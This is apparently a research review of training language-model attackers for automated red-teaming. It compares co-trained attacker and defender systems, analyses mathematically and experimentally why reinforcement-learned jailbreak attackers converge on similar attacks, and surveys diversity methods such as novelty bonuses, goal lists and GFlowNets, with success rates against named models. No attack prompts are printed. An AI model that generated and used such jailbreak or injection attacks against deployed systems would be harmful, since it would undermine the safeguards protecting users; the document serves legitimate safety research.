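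### Training the defender too

An attacker trained against a fixed target can keep using one successful attack throughout training. In co-training, the target also learns, so an overused attack should stop working.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares training an attacker against a fixed defender with training the attacker and defender together. In the co-trained system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles, and each role reasons in text that the other cannot see. GPT-4o sorted both sets of attacks using a list of 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks when the defender was fixed, while no tactic exceeded 30% with co-training. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with co-training.

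That is a large difference, but 4.6 is still a small part of a list of 35. Co-training by itself was also not enough to make the attacks varied. A version of Self-RedTeam without the hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, even less varied than those from the attacker with a fixed defender.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for the idealised game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always score at least zero by refusing everything. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, which scores below zero, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the defender below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium. So every reply must be safe by the reward model's standard.

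The proof relies on an attacker that would find any such prompt, but a real attacker whose rewards have levelled off may have stopped exploring. Self-RedTeam cut Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on the adversarial prompts of WildJailbreak, a jailbreak benchmark, from 86.4% to 48.9%, which is still far from the guarantee.

AdvGame, the system by Paulus and colleagues, uses separate models for the attacker and defender and avoids the win-or-lose scoring. If the attacker won whenever the defender gave a bad reply, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or evades a harmless one. The judge picks the better of two attacks instead of scoring each alone, and training uses these preferences. A version that used GRPO was unstable.

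Paulus and colleagues reversed the test by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, holding the attacker fixed and letting the defender learn. On HarmBench, the resulting defender failed 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% when both models learned. The gaps were much wider on WildJailbreak (16.6% compared with 8.5%) and on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts collected from real use (15.0% compared with 10.3%). An attacker that keeps learning therefore seems to produce a better defender, though the difference on HarmBench was small.

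Bullwinkel and colleagues got GRPO to work for co-training an attacker and a defender, partly by starting with an attacker that was already strong. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Their best defender, based on Qwen2.5-7B, cut failures on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. It did less well on attacks unlike those in its training, failing on 21.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, down from 85.9%, and 24.0% of DAN prompts, down from 39.3%.

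AdvGame's defender, trained from the same model, had lower failure rates on both. The two papers used different judges, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the judges probably don't explain the whole gap, because relative to their own starting points, AdvGame removed 72% of the failures on DAN and AdvGRPO removed 39%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their defender struggled because its attacker produced such a narrow range of attacks. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a defender against a more varied attacker. AdvGame had a similar problem with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, lowering its failure rate on DAN only from 49.3% to 42.0%, so GRPO is unlikely to be the only cause.

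OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red suggests that the number of defenders also matters. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained alone did worse on unfamiliar defenders and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. Attackers trained alongside a single learning defender often settled on a few strategies too. Adding many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to probe for the weaknesses of whichever defender it faced.

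In one demonstration, an attacker was trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for one often failed on others. Because the defenders were frozen, the variety in the attacks came from differences between defenders, not from co-training. These differences stop encouraging variety once the attacker finds an attack that works on all nine, because it then earns no extra reward for finding another.

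## Why trained attackers converge on similar attacks

Rewarding an attacker only for success could narrow its attacks in two ways. The highest-scoring attacker might be narrow, in which case even perfect training would produce it. Or a varied attacker might score just as well, but training might fail to preserve the variety. The mathematics of the reward helps to distinguish these possibilities, and two experiments from November 2026 suggest where in training the narrowing begins.

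### The best possible attacker

Suppose training could find the ideal attacker for one objective. Let r(x) be the share of tries on which attack x succeeds, π(x) the probability that the attacker writes it, and π_ref(x) the probability that the base model would have written it. The ideal attacker maximises

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which GRPO's per-token penalty estimates.

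The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) starts from the fact that the probabilities must sum to 1. It adds a term λ(Σ π(x) − 1) to enforce this, then sets the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero:

r(x) − β(log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(x) gives log π_ref(x) + r(x)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every attack. The ideal attacker is therefore

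π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare two outputs. The constant cancels, which leaves

π*(x₁)/π*(x₂) = π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂) × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β).

If two attacks succeed 60% and 50% of the time and β is 0.05, training multiplies the ideal attacker's odds of choosing the first over the second by e², or about 7.4. An attacker that started out using them equally often would end up choosing the better one 88% of the time. With β at 0.005, the value in both November experiments, the factor is about 485 million, so a 10-point difference in success is enough to make the ideal attacker abandon an attack that works half the time.

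A stronger penalty doesn't reward variety either, because it only keeps the attacker closer to the base model's output distribution. Suppose the base model is 20 times less likely to write the 60% attack than the 50% one. With β at 0.05, the ideal attacker still writes the weaker attack nearly three times as often as the better one. The better attack becomes more common only when β falls below about 0.033.

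If two attacks succeed equally often, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model, for any β. Narrowing among equally successful attacks must therefore come from the training process, not from the ideal solution.

This formula only approximates GRPO. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that GRPO puts the advantage, not the raw reward, in the exponent. The advantage depends on the attacker's current success rate p and multiplies every gap in reward by 1/√(p(1 − p)). That factor is 2 when half of the attacks succeed, which would raise the 7.4 above to about 55, and 3.3 when a tenth succeed, which would raise it to about 790. The ideal attacker also shifts as p changes during training. Mroueh's derivation leaves out clipping. Equally successful attacks still have equal advantages, so their ratio stays the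 same.

### Single texts and whole strategies

The formula compares single texts, and the result is different for strategies. In the November experiments, the defender chose its most likely token at every step, so a given text should either always succeed or always fail. A 60% success rate for a strategy therefore means that 60% of the texts written in that style work. With a small β, the ideal attacker would write only the texts that work, so if the base model used both strategies equally, the attacker would use the 60% strategy only 1.2 times as often as the 50% one.

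*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this ideal the filtered model, because it is the base model with its failures removed. Reaching it requires an attacker that can identify which texts will work. Otherwise, the attacker can raise its success rate only by moving to the better strategy, and the factor of 7.4 applies again.

Dymetman shows the problem with a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and succeeds if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences succeed. But the model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't check the first symbol when choosing the last. Its easiest way to succeed is to repeat one symbol. With β at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that do this, and with β at 0.1 it put 97% on a single one. The filtered model would have given the other six successful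 sequences about 49% between them. A language model is far more capable, but it also can't predict exactly which of its attacks a target will refuse.

### How training favours what is already common

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains how variety can disappear even among equally good outputs. GRPO gives every success in a group the same advantage, but a common attack appears in the group more often than a rare one, so training reinforces it more. This makes it even more common in the next group.

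Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing happens without any luck in the sampling. In their simplified model, every possible output has its own adjustable score, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two attacks, and a₁ and a₂ are their rewards minus the attacker's average reward, then

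d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

Suppose an attacker writes one attack 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both always succeed. Everything else it writes fails and can be treated as a single outcome with a probability of 60%. Solving the equations shows that when the success rate reaches 90%, the attacker writes the first attack 80% of the time and the second still only 10%, so the whole increase has gone to the attack that was already more common. In the ideal solution, the ratio stays at three to one, which would make the shares 67.5% and 22.5%.

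Sinha and colleagues call this collapse unavoidable, but its speed depends on how many attacks still fail. As the success rate approaches 100%, a₁ and a₂ both approach zero and the drift slows. How narrow an attacker becomes in this model depends partly on when its training stops.

Chance can also make attacks converge. In a toy experiment by Lochab and colleagues, several successful outputs began with equal probability, and GRPO amplified whichever one happened to appear more often until it dominated. Rare attacks can also drop out of training. An attack that the attacker writes once in a thousand tries will seldom appear in a group of 16, and it can't earn a reward unless it appears. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that with the KL penalty included, training is more likely to reinforce a correct output the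 more likely that output was under the base model.

These papers study toy problems and tasks such as mathematics, not attackers. Real networks also share weights between outputs, so making one attack more likely changes the probability of others.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed penalty cannot prevent concentration on one strategy when the gap in reward is large enough relative to β. In their experiments, models trained on reasoning problems eventually lost accuracy abruptly, which they attribute to the loss of alternative strategies. Tava's attackers, however, narrowed without any such fall in success. A likely reason is that different mathematics problems need different methods, while one framing can work for many forbidden requests. If so, developers cannot rely on a falling success rate to detect that an attacker has narrowed.

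### Three runs that ended in the same place

Tava set out to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in AdvGRPO. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both small open models. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 objectives, and a classifier gave each attack a reward of 1 or 0. After every second attacker update, the defender trained on some of the successful attacks. Tava did three runs of 24 attacker updates each.

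After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 objectives that were not part of its training. Tava used these to measure attack diversity retention, the share of the untrained attacker's variety that remains. If d_b(u) is the mean pairwise cosine distance between the attacks on objective b after update u, then

retention(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0).

The sums cover the 25 of 26 objectives that had at least two usable attacks at both points. A retention of 1 means attacks on the same objective are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

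On a fresh set of attacks at the end of training, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The 95% intervals were all below 0.75, the threshold Tava set in advance. By then, the share of objectives on which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender had risen from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

Retention declined unevenly, rising to 1.41 after the first update in one run and to 1.66 after the second in another. No run met the threshold at the checks a third and two-thirds of the way through. Tava stopped partly for budget reasons, but did so after seeing the intervals fall below 0.75 in all three runs, so the final intervals make the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

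The runs lost similar amounts of variety but ended with different mixtures of attacks. Tava used embeddings to sort successful attacks into seven broad families by strategy. At the last update, one family accounted for 79% of successes in the first run, while no family exceeded 32% in the third. Training several attackers from different random seeds might therefore find failures that one long run would miss, even if each attacker's attacks become less varied.

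### Six possible causes

Three similar runs can't show what caused the narrowing. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the follow-up study, Tava considers six candidates:

- **Defender adaptation:** the defender learns to refuse earlier attacks, which leaves fewer that work.
- **Success edge:** some attacks work better than others, even against a defender that never changes.
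- **Reward reinforcement:** each update makes successful attacks more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.
- **Row cap:** each update uses at most 512 attacks, and this sample might be less varied than the full batch.
- **Update size:** a few very large updates might push the attacker into a narrow range from which it recovers slowly.
- **Measurement:** the embeddings might show a decline that has more to do with the length of the attacks than with their strategies.

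To test them, Tava trained three attackers from the same random seed. The first trained against a learning defender, as before, the second against a frozen defender, and the third against a learning defender but with half the learning rate. The success rates in the table are the share of all attacks on the 26 objectives that succeeded against the untrained defender.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
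|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

An attacker can lose variety even when the defender doesn't adapt. By the end of training, the co-trained attacker had lost nearly as much variety as the one that faced a frozen defender, and the remaining difference of 0.033 could easily be chance. Co-training seemed to have preserved most of the attacker's variety halfway through, but at most it delayed the loss. The co-trained attacker's variety first fell below 0.75 six updates after the other attacker's.

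This complicates the case for co-training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found much more varied attacks with co-training than with a fixed defender, but they compared the two at only one point in training, so we can't tell whether co-training prevents convergence or only delays it. However, Tava's defender learned slowly, with about 12 small optimisation steps per update, and the attacker's success against it kept rising. A defender that learned faster might preserve more variety.

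Even the delay is uncertain. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings until the first defender update, but their retention already differed by 0.16 after two attacker updates. The frozen-defender run also had two very large early updates, with average divergences from the base model of 192 and then 2,562, while nearly all the others were below 3. Those two updates happened before the defenders differed, and they may have made this run narrow sooner. They can't explain all of the narrowing, because retention kept falling through the much smaller updates that followed.

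Attacks can narrow even without large updates. The divergence of the attacker with half the learning rate stayed at or below 1.2 for 19 updates, but the attacker still lost almost 30% of its variety. At the halfway point it had retained nearly all its variety, but only 16.3% of its attacks succeeded, so it had mostly learned less. When Tava compared the attackers at points where 40% to 50% of their attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 for the co-trained attacker, 0.75 for the one with half the learning rate and 0.68 for the one with the frozen defender. Each average rests on at most four points in training. The lower learning rate delayed the narrowing, but it didn't preserve more variety than ordinary co-training at similar success rates.

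Tava could rule out the row cap with more confidence, because the attacks selected for training were 98% to 101% as diverse as all the valid attacks on the same objectives.

### Winners are more alike from the start

The remaining explanations, the success edge and reward reinforcement, would work together. If some attacks succeed more often than others, and each update makes the attacker more likely to repeat successful attacks, it should drift towards those that succeed more often.

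In every batch, the successful attacks were closer together than the batch as a whole. The mean distance between them was 70% to 93% of the mean distance among all valid attacks on the same objectives, and the gap was present in the first batch, before any training. In the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were also closer together at all 72 updates. Their smaller number doesn't explain the gap, because a random subset has the same mean distance on average. If each update had made the attacker's whole range resemble its latest successes, a ratio of 80% would have halved the spread in about three rounds. The spread shrank much more slowly, so each update can have moved the attacker only part of the way toward those successes.

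New attacks also succeeded more often when they resembled old successes. Tava matched each attack to its nearest neighbour in the previous batch for the same objective. Over updates 2 to 12, attacks whose neighbour had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed, in all three runs. If defender adaptation were causing the narrowing, this advantage should shrink just after the defender learned to resist the old successes. In the co-trained run, it was about the same after a defender update (14.1 points) as at other times (12.7 points).

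The clearest sign of convergence was in the attacks' first four words. In the co-trained run, the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks at updates 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% at updates 21 to 24. The same openings spread across objectives, so attacks on different subjects also became more alike. Late in training, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time. Attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, but the attacker had almost stopped writing them.

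GRPO can make such good attacks less likely because it scores each attack relative to its group's average. Suppose 85% of a group's attacks use the common opening and succeed 62% of the time, while the rest succeed 52% of the time. The group's average success rate is then 60.5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. Attacks with the common opening have an average advantage of +0.03, and the alternatives have one of −0.17. At updates 17 to 21, Tava recorded average advantages near zero for the common opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the alternatives. The alternatives lose probability because they succeed slightly less often than attacks with the common opening, even though most of the alternatives succeed.

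This fits the theory of unequal rewards well, and the theory doesn't depend on anything specific to GRPO. Diversity also fell in Shelar and Desell's evolutionary searches, which breed new prompts from high-scoring ones without updating any weights. But the evidence is weaker for the reinforcement step than for the rest of the theory. If updates amplify whatever succeeds, a strategy family that is over-represented among successes should grow in the next batch. The correlation between over-representation and growth was only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier runs, and between 0.30 and 0.65 in the three new ones. Tava also did not test the link directly by measuring whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely.

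### What the distance measures can show

Some of the apparent narrowing comes from longer attacks. The average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418 in the follow-up study, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised final retention from 0.552 to 0.68 for the co-trained attacker, from 0.519 to 0.57 with the frozen defender and from 0.705 to 0.84 with half the learning rate. In the first study, the same comparison raised the final values to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and the intervals then extended above 0.75. The attackers still lost variety, but perhaps not the quarter that Tava's threshold requires.

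A measure based on wording showed no decline. For each pair of attacks, Tava calculated the share of three-word sequences that appeared in only one of the two. This distance began at about 0.95 and stayed within 4% of that value throughout.

The measure behind this objection could hardly have detected the change. Two 55-word attacks contain 53 three-word sequences each. If they share only a four-word opening, they have two sequences in common out of 104 distinct ones, and the distance is still 0.98. The result does show that the attackers were not copying themselves word for word. As in AdvGRPO, they seem to have kept a similar approach while varying the wording.

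Labels can mislead in the other direction, suggesting that variety is increasing while attacks within families become more alike. In one of the earlier runs, successes became more evenly divided among the strategy families as training went on, but the distance between attacks with the same family and objective fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

All of these distances come from one sentence encoder, and all the verdicts come from one classifier that no person checked. The attacker may therefore succeed more often because it has learned to exploit a quirk of that classifier. Scoring the saved attacks with a second classifier would test this explanation, and trying them on another defender would show whether the advantage comes from a weakness of Phi-4-mini. Neither test requires more training.

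The comparison between conditions is also limited because each condition was run only once. Tava planned in advance to measure retention over the first 12 updates, but decided to continue to 24 after seeing the results. The analyses of successful attacks and openings are exploratory as well. The decline itself is fairly convincing for this pair of models because it appeared in all six runs, but the explanation for it remains a well-supported guess. Neither study tested larger models or attacks that unfold over a conversation.

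### What a change of reward would settle

The missing experiment would change only the reward. Tava suggests adding a term that rewards differences between attacks, or adjusting the advantages within each group. If retention then rose while success stayed level, an attacker could be effective without the narrowing. If retention rose only as success fell, there would be a real tradeoff, and developers would have to decide how much success to give up for variety.

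Another version could isolate the effect of the training process. Randomly shuffling the judge's verdicts within each group would give every attack on an objective the same expected reward, so the ideal attacker would gain nothing by changing. Any remaining narrowing would have to come from sampling and the updates, as in the toy experiment by Lochab and colleagues. If the narrowing disappeared, differences in success between attacks would be the more likely cause.

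Either experiment needs several runs of each version. Early measurements would be of little use, because the standard deviation of retention across the first study's three runs was 0.30 over the first two updates. It fell to 0.03 over the last four updates, so three full runs with each reward should be enough to detect a difference of 0.1.

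## Training attackers to stay diverse

Tava's proposed experiment would reward an attacker for variety and change nothing else. Researchers have altered attackers' rewards to encourage variety since at least 2023, though they have seldom changed the reward alone. Some reward the attacker for differing from its past attacks. Others choose a varied list of goals before training starts, or train the attacker to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward instead of settling on the best one. Researchers can also leave the reward unchanged and keep repairing the target so that old attacks stop working.

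### A bonus for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, blamed repetition partly on a reward that gives the attacker no reason to try anything new. They borrowed a remedy from curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards a learning program for reaching unfamiliar situations. The attacker maximises the average of

r(x) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

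The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which is largest for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write. B₁ is minus the self-BLEU overlap between x and all earlier attacks, and B₂ is minus the sum of x's cosine similarities to them. Repeating an attack therefore lowers its reward.

Suppose attack A succeeds 60% of the time and attack C 30%, and their embeddings are at right angles. To keep the sums simple, let the only bonus be −λ times an attack's mean similarity to past attacks. If A makes up a share p of those, its total reward is 0.6 − λp, and C's is 0.3 − λ(1 − p). The two are equal when

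p = 0.5 + 0.15/λ.

With λ = 1, the attacker settles at 65% A and 35% C. With λ at 0.3 or less, it gains nothing by writing C. The bonus can keep a weaker attack in use only if its weight is large compared with the gap in success between the attacks.

Hong and colleagues first used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as both attacker and target. Their attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its attacks were more varied in wording and in embeddings. Against models tuned to follow instructions, it drew toxic replies more often than the ordinary attacker, and its attacks were again more varied. An earlier method, which rewarded variety in the target's replies, increased the variety of the attacks much less.

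The method worked less well for other groups. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, found that an attacker with a novelty bonus never succeeded against Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat, although its attacks on the Llama model were very varied, with a mean cosine distance of 0.85. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, ran the method three times against Gemma-3-4b-it. The average and spread of their success rates are consistent with two attackers that nearly always succeeded and one that never did.

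Adding the bonus to the success reward probably explains much of this. While every attack fails, the judge's score barely varies, so the attacker can learn only to be novel. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports a different problem, that bonuses based on the history of attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training goes on. This may be partly because the history grows long. After 10,000 attacks, another hundred copies of one attack can raise its mean similarity to the history by at most about 0.01.

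### Choosing the goals first

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) separates generating attack goals from training an attacker to achieve them. A language model first produces thousands of goals, either by extending a few examples or by rewriting a dataset of human red-teaming attempts. Each goal has its own yes-or-no question for a grader, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to achieve the goals, so the first step doesn't have to produce attacks that work.

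The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues multiply the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so a novel attack that fails earns almost nothing. The first attempt must stay close to a sample attack for its goal, and each later attempt earns

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

Taking the most similar attempt, not the average, means that a single near-copy in the history is enough to remove the reward.

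One version measures only similarity in style. It finds the directions in embedding space that the goals account for and removes each attack's component along them, leaving φ_style = φ − φP, where φ is the attack's embedding and P projects it onto those directions. Two attacks with the same framing but different goals then count as similar.

These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on ordinary forbidden requests, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

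| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, not trained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

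Compared with ordinary training, varied goals lowered the success rate by seven points and made attacks more than five times as diverse, but the attackers mostly ignored their goals. Judged by the goal's own question, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on repeated ones. The success reward averaged the score from that question with the score from a general moderation model, so an attack that drew any unsafe reply could earn half the reward even if the reply had nothing to do with the goal.

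A second task, planting instructions in material that the target reads, did not use a general moderation score. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, and their diversity was 0.20 or 0.21, close to the untrained attacker's 0.23. A list of goals seems to keep attacks varied only when the attacker cannot be rewarded for ignoring it.

### Two later diversity terms

*Jailbreak-R1* rewards variety within each GRPO group. It ranks a group's attacks by how little each resembles the others in wording and embedding, then converts the ranks into a bonus between 0 and 1. In the main stage, a successful attack receives 1 plus its bonus, and a failed one receives 0.

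The attacker can therefore learn from a group of 16 successes, which would otherwise provide no training signal. If the bonuses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the most unusual attack gets an advantage of +1.63 and the least unusual gets −1.63. But ranks don't reflect how much the attacks differ, so 16 near-copies would receive the same spread of advantages as 16 unrelated attacks.

On HarmBench, the finished attacker scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for diversity across eight targets and succeeded on 62% of requests to GPT-4o. Much of the variety seems to come from 2,000 example attacks that the model imitated before any reinforcement learning, because a version without them scored 0.84 to 0.88. The two later stages raised success but lowered diversity, even though both rewarded diversity. The main ablations remove whole stages, so they don't show how much further diversity would have fallen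 without that reward.

The experiment closest to Tava's is an ablation in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (NVIDIA, April 2026). The attacker in that paper accepts any goal written in plain language, including kinds of goals absent from its training. Its starting instructions also vary, because a larger model writes specific examples of each goal and suggests ways to disguise the request. The diversity term penalises similarity to a fixed set of attacks that the attacker generated before training.

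With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, the diversity term slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on unfamiliar goals. It also made successful attacks more varied than even the untrained model's. With Gemma-3-12b-it in both roles and three passes through the data instead of one, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. Without the term, the same settings had produced the best attacker. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers also weighted success and diversity equally throughout, so a smaller weight on diversity might have prevented the collapse.

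The fixed set is an odd choice for a diversity term because it only rewards new attacks for differing from the attacker's old ones. The new attacks could all be similar to each other and still earn the full reward. This didn't happen in the successful run, but nothing in the reward prevents it.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different aim from a reward maximiser. It should write each attack with probability

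p(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z = Σ R(x) over all possible attacks.

An attack with half the reward of another should appear half as often, not disappear. Lee and colleagues were the first to train a red-teaming attacker this way. Their reward is

R(x) = exp(E[log s(x, y)]/β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where s is the judge's probability that reply y is toxic. The second factor favours text that the base model finds natural. With γ = 1, the target distribution has the same form as the KL-regularised optimum, so the novelty lies less in the ideal attacker than in how training approaches it.

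Training minimises the trajectory-balance loss,

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

with Z as one more number to learn. Suppose attack A should appear 60% of the time and B 30%, but the attacker writes A 90% of the time and B 5%. If Z is right, the bracket is log(0.9/0.6) = +0.41 for A and log(0.05/0.3) = −1.79 for B. Reducing the loss makes A rarer and B more common, although both attacks work. The loss also applies to attacks saved from earlier in training, so the attacker can relearn one that it has stopped writing.

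A higher temperature β gives weaker attacks more weight. If two attacks are equally likely under the base model and the judge scores the replies to them 0.9 and 0.6, the odds of sampling the first over the second are (0.9/0.6)^(1/β).

| β | Odds in favour of the stronger attack | Share of the weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 0.03% |
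| 0.01 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | practically 0 |

At a high temperature, failing attacks can dominate because there are so many of them. Suppose there are a thousand failing attacks, each with a score of 0.01, for every attack that scores 0.9. At β = 1, the failures have a combined weight of 10 against 0.9, so the attacker would write failures 92% of the time. At β = 0.1, the failures have almost no weight, but neither does an attack that scores 0.6.

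Lee and colleagues found this trade-off when they tried values of β from 0.01 to 1. The GFlowNet lost much of either its variety or its success. To solve this, they saved every attack above a quality threshold during training, then discarded the trained attacker and trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the saved attacks. Against Gemma-2b-it, this second stage raised the success rate from 11.6% to 85.2%, and it made the result much less sensitive to β.

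The second stage gives every saved attack equal weight, so the final attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward. It imitates attacks from the whole search, including those the GFlowNet had stopped producing. Any attacker's training log could be used this way if it contained enough varied successes. The novelty-bonus attacker's log did not, with no successes against Llama-2-7b-chat compared with 9,021 in the GFlowNet's log.

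Variety also helped the attacks work on other models. An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma-2b-it, but its prompts were nearly identical, and none of them worked on nine of the ten other models tested. The two-stage attacker's success rates on those ten models ranged from 23% to 77%.

### A loss that does not need Z

Z is a sum over every possible attack, so nobody can compute it, and a bad estimate distorts every update. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) removed it by comparing attacks in pairs:

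L(x₁, x₂) = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

This is the squared difference between the two attacks' trajectory-balance brackets, so log Z cancels. For A and B above, the difference is 0.41 + 1.79 = 2.20. The ideal attacker is the same as before.

The program also ignores pairs of attacks whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise. It drops the reward's factor for natural text and instead gives no reward to any attack whose least likely tokens are too improbable, which rules out gibberish.

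In the test, each attacker made 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The successful attacks were grouped by embedding similarity, and each group counts as one unique attack. PPO, in the table, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Attacker | Success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
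| *Jailbreak-R1* | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The comparison puts *Jailbreak-R1* at a disadvantage, because Kwon and colleagues used its published weights without retraining it on this target. It had only about 75 successes, nearly all of them unique. Stable-GFlowNet found more successful attacks per query but with more repetition, as its roughly 950 successes fell into 134 groups, or about seven per group.

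The largest gain came from replacing the old factor for natural text with the gibberish rule, which raised the number of unique attacks the GFlowNet found with the ordinary loss from 14 to 67. The pairwise loss raised the count to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121. Perez and colleagues had kept attackers close to the base model to protect variety, but here that constraint limited variety the most. With neither the natural-text factor nor the gibberish rule, the attackers converged on gibberish and found no attacks.

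Two attacks that work equally well should be equally common, but once the loss ignores pairs with similar rewards, it no longer compares them directly. It can balance them only by comparing each with a third attack whose reward is clearly different.

Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on how the attacks were grouped. After they trained the target to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still worked. When they instead trained the target to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks still worked. Stable-GFlowNet had found failures that the older method missed, at least on this very small target.

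Proportional sampling does not guarantee varied output in practice. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied the two-stage method of Lee and colleagues to attacks in English and Turkish. In one comparison, the method raised the success rate from 8% to 79% but reduced the mean similarity between attacks only from 0.62 to 0.54, which they acknowledge is high. Training with Llama Guard as the judge instead of Qwen's equivalent gave fewer successes and more variety in English, but the reverse in Turkish.

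*DiveR-CT* raises the more basic objection that matching probabilities to rewards gives the attacker no incentive to look for kinds of attack it has never written. The loss can correct a rare attack's share only after the attacker has written that attack once.

### Repairing the target during the search

Yun and colleagues address that problem by changing the target. They train a GFlowNet attacker for a while, then fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks found so far. They also reset the attacker to its starting weights, empty its store of saved attacks, and train it again on the updated target, where the old attacks no longer work. After several rounds, they train a final attacker to imitate the attacks from every round.

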